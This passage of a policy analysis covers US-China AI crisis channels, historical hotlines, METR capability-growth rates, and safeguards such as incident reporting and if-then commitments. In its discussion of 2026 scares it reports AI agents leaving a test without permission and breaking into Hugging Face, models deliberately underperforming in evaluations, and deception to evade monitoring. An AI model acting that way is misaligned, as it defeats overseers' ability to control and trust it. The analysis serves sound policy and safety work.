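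Ruhl gives two examples of when governments might need the line. In the first, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military would want to tell China that whatever the drone did next was unintended. In the second, a third country's AI starts gathering money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the United States and China might have only minutes to act together.

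Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, propose a narrower channel. It would carry technical facts about accidents, loss of control, misuse by criminals and theft of models. It would exclude clearly hostile acts by either state and arguments about who was to blame. Reporting would be voluntary. Officials would also use the channel for routine exchanges so that it would work in an emergency.

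The proposed hosts for the channel are civilian because political quarrels disrupt military contacts most easily. In Washington, the State Department would lead, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests advanced models. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry would lead together with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator. The State Department already runs the American end of the link set up for the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987, so it knows how to staff such a line.

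Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency arises. The institute also runs CATALINK, a project that aims to build a global communications system robust enough to help prevent or contain a conflict.

| | Ruhl | Karson and Koh | American proposal of 20 September | Agreement of 25 September |
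|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which incidents | Accidents with civilian or military AI | Urgent, large-scale dangers that both sides share | Those that amount to national security events | "AI incidents" |
| Who answers | Senior leaders | Diplomats and technical agencies | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| What they must say | Details of accidents, perhaps also notice of training runs and new military systems | Technical facts, voluntarily | That an incident has happened | Unspecified |
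| What follows | The two governments manage the crisis together | Depends on which of three tiers the case falls into | Unspecified | Unspecified |

The agreement is bilateral and covers only communication, as Karson and Koh recommended. It leaves almost all their other questions open. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents was much more specific about what governments must report and to whom, but its drafters had help from the IAEA, and no comparable agency exists for AI.

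Deciding which incidents count will be difficult. Karson and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and "requires an urgent large-scale response". Neither of the 2026 scares would have qualified, because Mythos was an announcement and the damage at Hugging Face was small. A lower threshold would catch more early warnings, but it would require companies to tell a rival government about embarrassing failures that harmed nobody. Routine exchanges might be a better place to discuss those failures.

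Governments also have to find out about an incident before they can report it. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the July break-in. If the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials might have told Beijing, wrongly but in good faith, that no American system was responsible. Karson and Koh accept that both countries' systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped, but they want to start on the channel now because those systems could take too long to mature.

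### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have two publicly known crisis lines: a hotline between the capitals, set up in 1998, and a telephone link between their defence ministries, added in 2008. Karson and Koh report that calls on the 1998 hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the aircraft collision of 2001.

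The defence link has done little better. China left it dormant in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China never formally suspended the link, but after Pelosi's visit it cancelled several other military talks, which Karson and Koh think made the link effectively unusable. Even in normal times, a caller has to give 48 hours' notice, which makes the link useless in many emergencies.

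The link has one reported success. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the link to reassure his counterpart and promise to call ahead if an attack was coming. The United States failed to offer similar reassurance after Able Archer, when analysts mistook Soviet alarm for propaganda.

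Ruhl warns that hotlines are hard to judge from the public record, because governments keep most crisis communications secret, so calls that worked may be missing. Still, Washington and Moscow kept using their hotline during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, even while threatening each other. China's silence in several of its worst disputes with the United States is a bad sign for any new line.

### Why a government might not answer

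Centralised decision-making is one likely reason why Chinese officials may not answer the telephone after a collision. An official who answers has to say something, but only the top leaders can decide China's position. Until they do, it is safer for the official not to answer. Silence may therefore mean that Beijing has not made up its mind. The Soviet government behaved similarly in the first days after Chernobyl.

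Karson and Koh try to avoid this problem by sending technical facts directly to specialists rather than through political leaders. That would help only if the leaders had authorised it beforehand. A Chinese regulator who told the Americans about a rogue Chinese model without permission would take a serious personal risk, and an American official might hesitate too. Both governments would need standing orders on what their officials may say in the first hours of an incident.

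A government may also fear that good communication will encourage its rival to take risks. If American pilots know that a telephone call can calm a dispute after a collision, they have less reason to stay away from the Chinese coast. Redden and Saunders found that China has sometimes wanted American surveillance to be risky, and a working hotline would make it safer. Beijing might likewise see an AI channel as permission for American companies to run dangerous tests and apologise afterwards.

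This fear should matter less for AI accidents than for spy planes. An American surveillance flight is meant to gain something at China's expense, and China loses little by making it more dangerous. But an AI agent loose on the internet might already be inside Chinese computers, so Beijing would hurt itself by ignoring a warning. Persuading either government to give such a warning may be harder. The government would reveal what its own country's model can do and that the developers had lost control of it, which the other side could use as an argument for sanctions.

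### What the dialogue should attempt

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want a modest exchange between technical experts from the two countries. They would compare how each side tests models before release and guards against cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. The proposal borrows the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would adopt the practices it found useful without asking for anything in return, so neither could delay the other by refusing to sign an agreement.

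MacCarthy and Schonander think other proposals ask for too much too early. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests agreed red lines for cyber operations, biology and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave such limits until contact had built some trust. They call for a gradual process, which suggests this would take years. They would also exclude chip exports and pressure on China to restrict its downloadable models, because Beijing would see that pressure as an attempt to hold it back.

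Others think that this would leave out the most important subject. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September talks, argues that research on controlling AI needs time above all, and that the two governments should discuss how to slow development enough to provide it. It cites an open letter, signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, that asked the US government to support such efforts. It proposed five results for the talks:

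- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat";
- a working group on the pace of development, with a date for its next meeting;
- a declaration that both countries should publish research on controlling AI;
- a joint statement by the two presidents.

The September agreement delivered the first of these in principle. It also set a date for more talks, but neither government mentioned the pace of AI development. The presidents issued separate texts instead of a joint statement.

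The Center for American Progress argues from China's self-interest rather than from trust between the two countries. The Chinese Communist Party, it says, wants to stay in power and has reason to fear that an American company will rush out a model nobody can control. A post by China's state broadcaster in early September was somewhat encouraging because it called for distinguishing real security threats from "what is merely technological competition". The broadcaster also demanded that the United States apply any rules to its own companies first. The Center replies that Washington had already restricted American models more than Chinese ones.

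Neither leadership has asked for a slowdown. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." This could be an opening for talks, since it implies that Chinese agreement might change the US position, but the history of MIRVs suggests it could also be an excuse, because a government that is ahead may not want an agreement. A modest exchange may be easier to agree on, but officials could compare safety tests every month without slowing development.

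Xiao takes the distrust as given and thinks the dialogue should reduce misunderstandings without trying to end the competition. She criticises Washington for asking to discuss shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not publishing an agenda of its own. She also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI but governments have the authority to act in a crisis. An official at either end of a hotline could therefore receive an accurate warning and not understand it.

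She proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building a more formal system later. This would not settle which incidents count or oblige anyone to report them, but the two governments could exchange names and telephone numbers without first agreeing on chips, downloadable models or the pace of development.

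## How much AI progress fits into the time an agreement takes

Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel less than six months after the Mythos announcement, though they have not yet opened it. According to premise 4, AI changes too much while governments are learning, so the delays in all these cases need to be compared with a measure of AI progress. At recent rates, the length of task that AI can handle would double one to three and a half times in the five to ten months that the quicker agreements took. It would double ten times or more in a negotiation as long as the first strategic arms talks.

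### Response times side by side

| Scare | Response | Groundwork time | Scare to signature | Scare to working safeguard | What was ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline | At least 4 years | Under 8 months | 10 months | Proposals from both sides |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Test ban | 7½ years | Just over 9 months | 11½ months | A complete draft |
| None | First strategic arms agreements | No scare to count to | 64 months from Johnson's letter | 68 months from the letter | A theory, but no text |
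| Able Archer, 1983 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | About a year | 3 years 10 months | 4 years 5 months | Two senators' proposal |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on notifying accidents | At least 2 years | 5 months | 6 months | The IAEA and its guidelines |
| Mythos, 2026 | Trump's order | About 2½ years | 8 weeks | Under 4 months | Biden's testing rules |
| Mythos, 2026 | US-China channel | At least 22 months | Announced after 5 months 18 days, unsigned | None yet | Researchers' proposals |
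| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | OpenAI's wider monitoring | Unknown | None needed | Under 7 weeks | Monitoring software already in use elsewhere |

The groundwork column stops at the scare, so the eight years of test-ban talks count as seven and a half.

OpenAI and President Trump responded fastest because neither needed a rival's consent. Where a scare clearly helped bring rivals together, they took five to ten months to reach an agreement. Apart from the test ban, these agreements were about communication. The test ban already had a finished draft, and each side could check compliance with its own instruments. The risk reduction centres took much longer, but Able Archer probably had little to do with them.

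The table probably overstates how often scares lead to agreements, because a scare that led to nothing has no response time to list. It therefore omits the false missile warnings of November 1979 and September 1983, as well as Three Mile Island. It also leaves out the harder agreements that came later, one on reactor safety eight years after Chernobyl and one banning all nuclear tests 34 years after the Cuban crisis.

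### Converting months into doublings

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The model's "time horizon" is the human working time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

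On METR's current tasks, the time horizon rose from about three and a half minutes for a March 2023 version of GPT-4 to five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Growth has been roughly exponential. If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*D* during a delay of *T* months.

With a *D* of four months, the ten months from the Cuban crisis to a working hotline would contain 2.5 doublings, a factor of 5.7. If the best model at the start of that period could do two-hour tasks, the best model at the end could do tasks of more than 11 hours.

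The right value of *D* is uncertain. In January 2026 METR (2026) published three doubling times, which differ in how far back the data go. The horizon doubled every 196 days counting from 2019, every 131 days counting from 2023, and every 89 days counting from 2024. The first assumes that the long-run trend is the best guide, and the last that the recent, faster pace will continue. The assumed four months is closest to the middle figure. Applied to the delays above, the three rates give these factors of growth:

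| Delay | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to signature (153 days) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Mythos to the announced channel (171 days) | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Cuba to the signed test ban (281 days) | 2.7 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Cuba to a working hotline (306 days) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 11 |
| Johnson's letter to the arms agreements (1,952 days) | About 1,000 | About 31,000 | About 4 million |

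The calculation requires only the doubling time, which is much more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If every human time were wrong by the same proportion, all the horizons would shift together and the growth rate would stay the same. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that would affect the growth rate and that the post could not rule out.

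### Why 65,536 is not a forecast

Johnson's letter and the agreements of May 1972 were 64 months apart. If AI time horizons double every four months, they would double 16 times in that period, growing by a factor of 65,536. In early 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A horizon 65,536 times as long would correspond to a task that takes one expert nearly 400 years of full-time work. It is hard to say what such a task would be or how anyone could measure the time a person would need for it.

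METR's measurements stop far short of this. They are unreliable above 16 hours, because the newest models can do nearly all the tasks in the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of those. For Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

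Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Some of the rapid growth of 2023 and 2024 may have come from models moving through this easier range. That is a reason to be careful with the fastest doubling time, though models have since kept up a rapid pace on longer tasks.

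Small errors in the rate also matter more over longer periods. METR's slowest and fastest rates give results that differ by a factor of less than four over ten months, but about 4,000 over 64 months. Nobody knows whether any of the three rates could last five years, because developers would have to keep finding more computing power and better methods.

The figure of 65,536 is useful only as a warning that a negotiator who expects to take five years cannot know what the agreement will have to cover. Forecasters have trouble even with much shorter periods. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would stay below 15 hours. By early March, Cotra considered these forecasts much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

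### What agents did at OpenAI between March and October

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They are self-contained, have clear instructions, and a computer can check the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks instead at what agents do inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures for research tasks that agents completed without human help:

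| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These success rates can be roughly compared with METR's time horizons, although doubling a success rate is not the same as doubling a time horizon, because success cannot exceed 100 per cent. In October agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March at tasks half as long. The length of task they could handle at that fairly low success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. This is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend, assuming that researchers gave the agents similar kinds of work in both months.

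The success rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. A government that waits seven months will therefore find AI much better at some tasks but still unreliable at others.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate both the level and the growth of AI's abilities. An extrapolation for September 2026 puts the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time at 26.7 hours, while data from inside OpenAI suggest about 12 minutes and data from inside Google about nine. METR would accept part of this criticism, since it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

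For judging delays, Naam's argument about how fast the time horizon grows matters more than the one about how long it is. A horizon that starts at 12 minutes and doubles every four months is still 5.7 times as long after ten months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short time to measure a trend, but if the slower growth continues, governments have more time than METR's figures suggest.

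Other evidence suggests that there is less time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports on a METR study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and attributed most of the speedup to AI doing AI research. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the ten months the hotline took would contain five doublings, a 32-fold increase instead of a 5.7-fold one.

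The speed-up may be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Answers in diplomacy and most government work are harder to check. Still, better programming speeds up AI research, so progress there could lead to broader progress later.

### A century in a decade

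In an intelligence explosion, AI does AI research and so sharply speeds up its own improvement. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. Each year, the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold and the models become about ten times more efficient, so the amount of work AI can do grows about 25-fold. While AI contributes little to research, this growth hardly affects total research effort. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, most of the growth comes from AI, and total effort grows far faster than it ever has.

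To show what much faster progress might be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. In that decade, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's demands. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, thought that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours in the real crisis, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

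The danger comes from technology speeding up while people do not. If everything went ten times faster, including human thought, only the dates would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture the mismatch as technology advancing at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Suppose diplomats in 1962 had negotiated the hotline at their actual pace while weapons technology advanced ten times as fast. The ten months they took would have contained 100 months of technical change. By the time the hotline opened in August 1963, weapons would have reached the level of February 1971, when American missiles with MIRVs were already on alert. The 64 months of the strategic arms talks would have contained more than 53 years of change.

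The hotline would still have been useful in that world. The two governments were in fact still using it in 1971. A promise to warn a rival about an accident does not depend much on what the technology can do. But the limits on launchers in the Interim Agreement of 1972 meant less as engineers fitted more warheads to each missile. Rapid progress is a much bigger problem for agreements that limit capabilities than for those that improve communication. The same probably applies to AI, where a rule for models above a fixed skill level could be out of date before it takes effect.

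Researchers disagree about how likely the compressed century is. Tom Davidson, who studies such feedback loops, breaks the question into three steps in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026). Better AI has to produce more research work, that work has to add to total research effort even when computing power is fixed, and the effort has to produce still better AI. METR's findings convinced Davidson that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected. They changed his view of an explosion less, because researchers may still run short of computing power for experiments. He considers an explosion "far from inevitable". MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect slower progress in fields that need expensive or lengthy experiments, such as drug development.

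### Why there may be enough time

Optimists can point to 2026. OpenAI extended its monitoring within seven weeks of the break-in, less than half of a four-month doubling period. A few companies develop the most capable models, and each can change how it trains and tests them without a treaty. Some of their new rules should also last, such as OpenAI's rule on pausing a test after a serious alarm, which does not go out of date when the next model arrives.

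Gradual progress should also produce many small scares before a large one. AI that can do minor damage will probably come before AI that can do great damage, and some of it will fail where others can see. The American and Soviet navies learned from collisions and near collisions. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had entered outside systems during tests. If such events keep happening, governments can begin work on an agreement after the first and use the later ones to finish it.

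This argument depends on small gains in ability bringing only small increases in danger. Benchmarks can't establish that, because a higher score usually means a better model but doesn't show how much more harm the model could do. An agent that can complete nine of the ten steps in an attack may be harmless, and a small improvement that lets it complete the tenth could make it dangerous.

AI could also help governments work faster by analysing proposals, searching for signs of cheating and translating messages instantly. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools for negotiation and decision-making before an intelligence explosion begins. In the test-ban talks, such tools might have found the American error about Soviet earthquakes sooner, but only if they had access to the secret data. Faster drafting would not have changed Khrushchev's refusal of a limited ban in the spring of 1963.

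### Scares that come too late or do not warn

Pessimists doubt that the right kind of scare will come at the right time. There may be no public scare at all, because companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a prototype that the public would never have seen. If it had damaged one of OpenAI's own systems instead, outsiders might not have heard about it for a long time. Models also sometimes deliberately perform badly in researchers' tests, which could hide a danger until it is serious.

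A scare can also be too ambiguous to act on. Historians still disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was, and security specialists disagreed about whether OpenAI's agents had gone rogue or merely cheated. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 alarmed many people simply by showing how capable AI had become. Thousands of researchers signed open letters, and several governments set up institutes to test models. The main international result was a non-binding declaration at a British summit a year later.

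The worst possibility is that the first unmistakable scare is itself a catastrophe. A scare helps only if it comes after AI is dangerous enough to frighten people and before it is dangerous enough to do irreparable harm. Rapid progress shortens this interval. Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon doubles three times between these two points. If each doubling takes four months, governments have a year, which is enough time to set up another hotline. If each takes two months, they have only six months, which is too short. Nobody knows the real number, but optimists and pessimists disagree largely about whether the interval is longer than the time governments need to respond.

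Governments also cannot speed up as easily as technology. After Trump and Xi approved talks on AI, their officials still took 18 weeks, or about one doubling time, to begin them. AI may help officials prepare for talks, but their leaders' time remains limited.

Fear can also make rivals compete harder, as when the Soviet Union built missiles after the Cuban crisis. Mythos probably made Washington more willing to talk to Beijing, but it also showed how valuable such a model could be. The Hugging Face break-in was less likely to spur competition, because it showed a company losing control of its own system. Scares that reveal a loss of control may therefore be better for cooperation than those that reveal a new capability, though the same event can reveal both.

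On balance, the evidence supports premise 4 for limits on what AI can do. Rivals have rarely agreed on limits within a year unless most of the work was already done, and at METR's rates there are two to four doublings even in one year. The premise is too strong for communication and accident procedures unless progress speeds up much more, because governments and companies have set these up in months and they remain useful as models improve.

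### Five conditions for agreement after a scare

Three conditions help to explain why Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island did not: an institution that could act, clear attribution and harm across borders. Two others, political alignment and a ready solution, matter as well. The two AI scares of 2026 met some of them:

| Condition | Mythos | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| An institution that can act | No counterpart to the IAEA; officials used trade talks | The same |
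| Clear attribution | Yes, since Anthropic announced it | Yes, but only after nine days |
| Harm across borders | Potentially, since the flaws were in software used worldwide | Little; both companies were American |
| Political alignment | Partial, helped by a truce in the trade war | Partial |
| A ready solution | Proposals for a channel | Proposals for a channel, but none for limits that both governments accepted |

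The next incident may be harder to attribute. OpenAI had records of what its agents did and chose to publish an account. A government might not admit that an attack came from its own laboratory, and if someone had altered a freely available model, investigators would have to decide whether the developer or the user was responsible.

All five conditions together helped protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy ozone. Industry lobbied successfully against regulation for ten years. After scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol within about two years. The United Nations Environment Programme had already built a framework for negotiation, and the chemical company DuPont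 had developed profitable substitutes, which gave it a reason to support controls.

Covid-19 harmed every country, but having the World Health Organization in place did not make up for the lack of political agreement. Governments disputed where the virus came from, and rivalry between the United States and China made cooperation harder. The organisation's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted one only in 2025, without the United States.

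These conditions are more useful as a checklist than for prediction. They come from a handful of cases, and one of them, political alignment, is so close to agreement itself that it explains little. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed quickly on the hotline in 1963, even though they negotiated directly and the Cuban missile crisis had done no physical harm across borders.

Limits on AI would need much more political alignment than a hotline or an incident channel, because the leading country would have to give up some of its advantage. In the ozone case, alignment came when DuPont found it could make money from substitutes for CFCs. No leading AI company has yet found a comparable way to profit from slower progress.

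## Safeguards that could be ready before an AI crisis

Premise 5 is that safeguards against an AI disaster have to be ready before the crisis if rivals take too long to agree on limits after a scare. By December 2026, researchers, companies and governments had proposed at least seven kinds of safeguard. One was already law in California, which has required AI developers to report serious incidents since January. Most of the others were still proposals or voluntary promises.

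### Rules of conduct for autonomous craft

Armed forces increasingly use drones that can steer, and sometimes fight, without waiting for orders. When such a drone meets another country's forces, observers cannot tell whether an officer intended its behaviour or it malfunctioned. In a 2021 report for the think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the naval agreement of 1972. Their agreement would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near other countries' forces, especially at sea and in the air. Governments could also notify each other before sending such craft into disputed areas, and their officers could consult over a hotline when something went wrong.

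Horowitz and Scharre also draw on the precedent of prize law, which European states developed from the twelfth century to govern how ships could attack and seize other ships in wartime. A captain at sea could not ask his government for instructions, so he needed to know in advance which ships he could attack and how to treat their crews. An autonomous drone operating without human instructions similarly needs rules set in advance.

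These rules need less inspection than most agreements about AI, because outsiders can see whether a drone keeps its distance even though they can't see its program. The best rules are those that a country would hurt itself by breaking. If soldiers pretend to surrender and then open fire, for example, their enemy may stop accepting real surrenders. A country could begin alone by announcing that its drones will never fire first but will fire back. If every country followed this rule, no drone would start shooting.

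Existing rules cover encounters with uncrewed craft badly. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it. According to Shugart's *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the pilot's behaviour would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The United States and China signed rules for air and sea encounters in 2014, but these appear to exclude uncrewed warships. They include guidance against shining lasers at people but none on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its controls. Shugart suggests Washington could simply declare that it will apply the old rules to uncrewed craft. A negotiated agreement could go further and include a signal that a drone is out of control.

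A declaration would take weeks. A negotiated agreement would probably take more than a year, since the two navies needed 18 months even after the Soviet Union had accepted talks. Little groundwork exists. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by the charity Founders Pledge, describes a workshop that followed the charity's $100,000 grant to CNAS. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before. A later CNAS study, *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), covers uncrewed craft in the Indo-Pacific. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* Horowitz still presents the incidents agreement as something governments could do. In November 2026, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans should be involved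 in military decisions, but it sets no rules for encounters.

Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that governments should act now, while the design of military AI systems can still change. The history of submarines suggests that rules are more likely to work if they are written before navies depend on a tactic. Prize law required a warship to stop a merchant ship and look after its crew, but a submarine that surfaced to do so risked destruction. Governments tried to regulate submarines early in the twentieth century, but the advantage of ignoring the rules was too great.

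These safeguards will not restrain a government that wants a confrontation. India and China had several agreements to keep their border calm when deadly clashes broke out there in 2020. Shugart reports that exercises suggest such measures may fail in a full-blown crisis, though drones may then help because losing one leaves no deaths to avenge.

AI can also mislead people, so drones are only part of the problem. In 2023 OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on confidence-building measures for the large models behind chatbots. In the resulting report, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues feared that these models could cause accidents, help weapons to spread and interfere with diplomacy. Besides hotlines, they considered sharing information about incidents and holding joint exercises.

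### Notice before a training run or a risky test

The superpowers warned each other before missile tests so that neither would mistake one for an attack. A government or company could similarly give notice before it trains a very large AI model. Biden's October 2023 executive order briefly required American developers to tell their own government about plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

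A voluntary notice needs no inspection, but it proves little about the runs a country chooses not to mention. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a stricter version. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above an agreed amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint office would compare these records with lists of each country's chips and ask to visit when it found a discrepancy.

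This would not restrain either side's progress, so it is easier to accept than a limit. Daley thinks both governments might want it if neither expected a small lead to last and both feared a surprise. A government that expects its lead to be decisive would not have that reason to agree. The history of MIRVs suggests that even a temporary lead can make a government reluctant.

The amount of computation is also an imperfect sign of danger. Suppose developers halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. After three years, they could build an equally capable model with an eighth of the computation, well below a threshold it would once have exceeded. They can also spread a training run across several sites, or improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer. And discovering an undeclared run gives no early warning if someone has already copied the finished model.

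Advance notice of risky tests might be more useful in the near term. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test of hacking ability, and no rule about training runs would have flagged it. Suppose OpenAI had told a government office that it would be running agents with reduced safeguards in July, and had named someone to call. When Hugging Face found an unknown AI system on its servers, the office could have asked OpenAI to check. It might then have taken less than nine days to identify the intruder. Like notice of a missile launch, the warning would have helped people understand what they were seeing, though it would not have made the test safer.

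Companies and a government office could arrange this within months. By December 2026, no public agreement between the United States and China required notice of either kind. The secret federal framework of August concerns models close to release. Amodei thinks testing should be compulsory and should cover loss of control and automated research as well as hacking and biological weapons (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body to test the leading companies' models, according to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026).

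### Reporting incidents and near misses

Pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not fine pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. The system collects near misses that nobody would otherwise hear about, because it addresses the fear of blame that Sagan found in the nuclear forces.

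AI reporting laws rely more on penalties. California's SB 53 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

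SB 53 mostly covers events that have already hurt someone. It counts four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control that leads to death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

A near miss counts only if it involves deception, shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and did not come from a test meant to provoke the deception.

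The events of 2026 show how much this definition matters. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and told the public a day later. Reporting deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days would have fallen on 23 July or 4 August, so neither would have made OpenAI speak sooner. But an agent had reached the internet without permission around 26 May. If that had counted as an incident, a report would have been due by 29 May or 10 June, at least a month before the break-in. It probably did not count, because nobody was hurt and the danger was far from obvious.

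A law on near misses would therefore need a lower threshold and some protection for companies that report, so that they answer honestly. Someone would also have to read the reports. From 2027 California will publish yearly summaries without companies' names, which may be too slow when models change every few months. Reporting deadlines also don't help if a company doesn't notice what its models are doing.

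Still, these laws are good evidence that governments can act before a crisis. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, then signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect three months later. New York enacted its law that December. Both were enacted before the scares of 2026. Congress could still override them. Amodei argues that any federal law should let states go further, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, at least for the most advanced models.

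### Agreeing on the response in advance

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action once a stated sign of danger appears. People are more likely to agree on a response while the danger is hypothetical than in the middle of a crisis, when stopping would cost somebody money. A commitment for hacking tests might look like this:

| Part | Content | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agent connects to a computer outside its test without permission | |
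| First action | Staff stop every run of that model and preserve the records | 30 minutes |
| Notice | The developer tells the computer's owner, the government and other leading developers | 24 hours |
| Restart | An outside evaluator confirms that the developer has fixed the cause | None |

Under this commitment, OpenAI would have stopped its agents around 26 May, 46 days before they broke into Hugging Face. This example benefits from hindsight, but people could have named an agent leaving its test as a warning sign beforehand. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alarms is a commitment of this kind.

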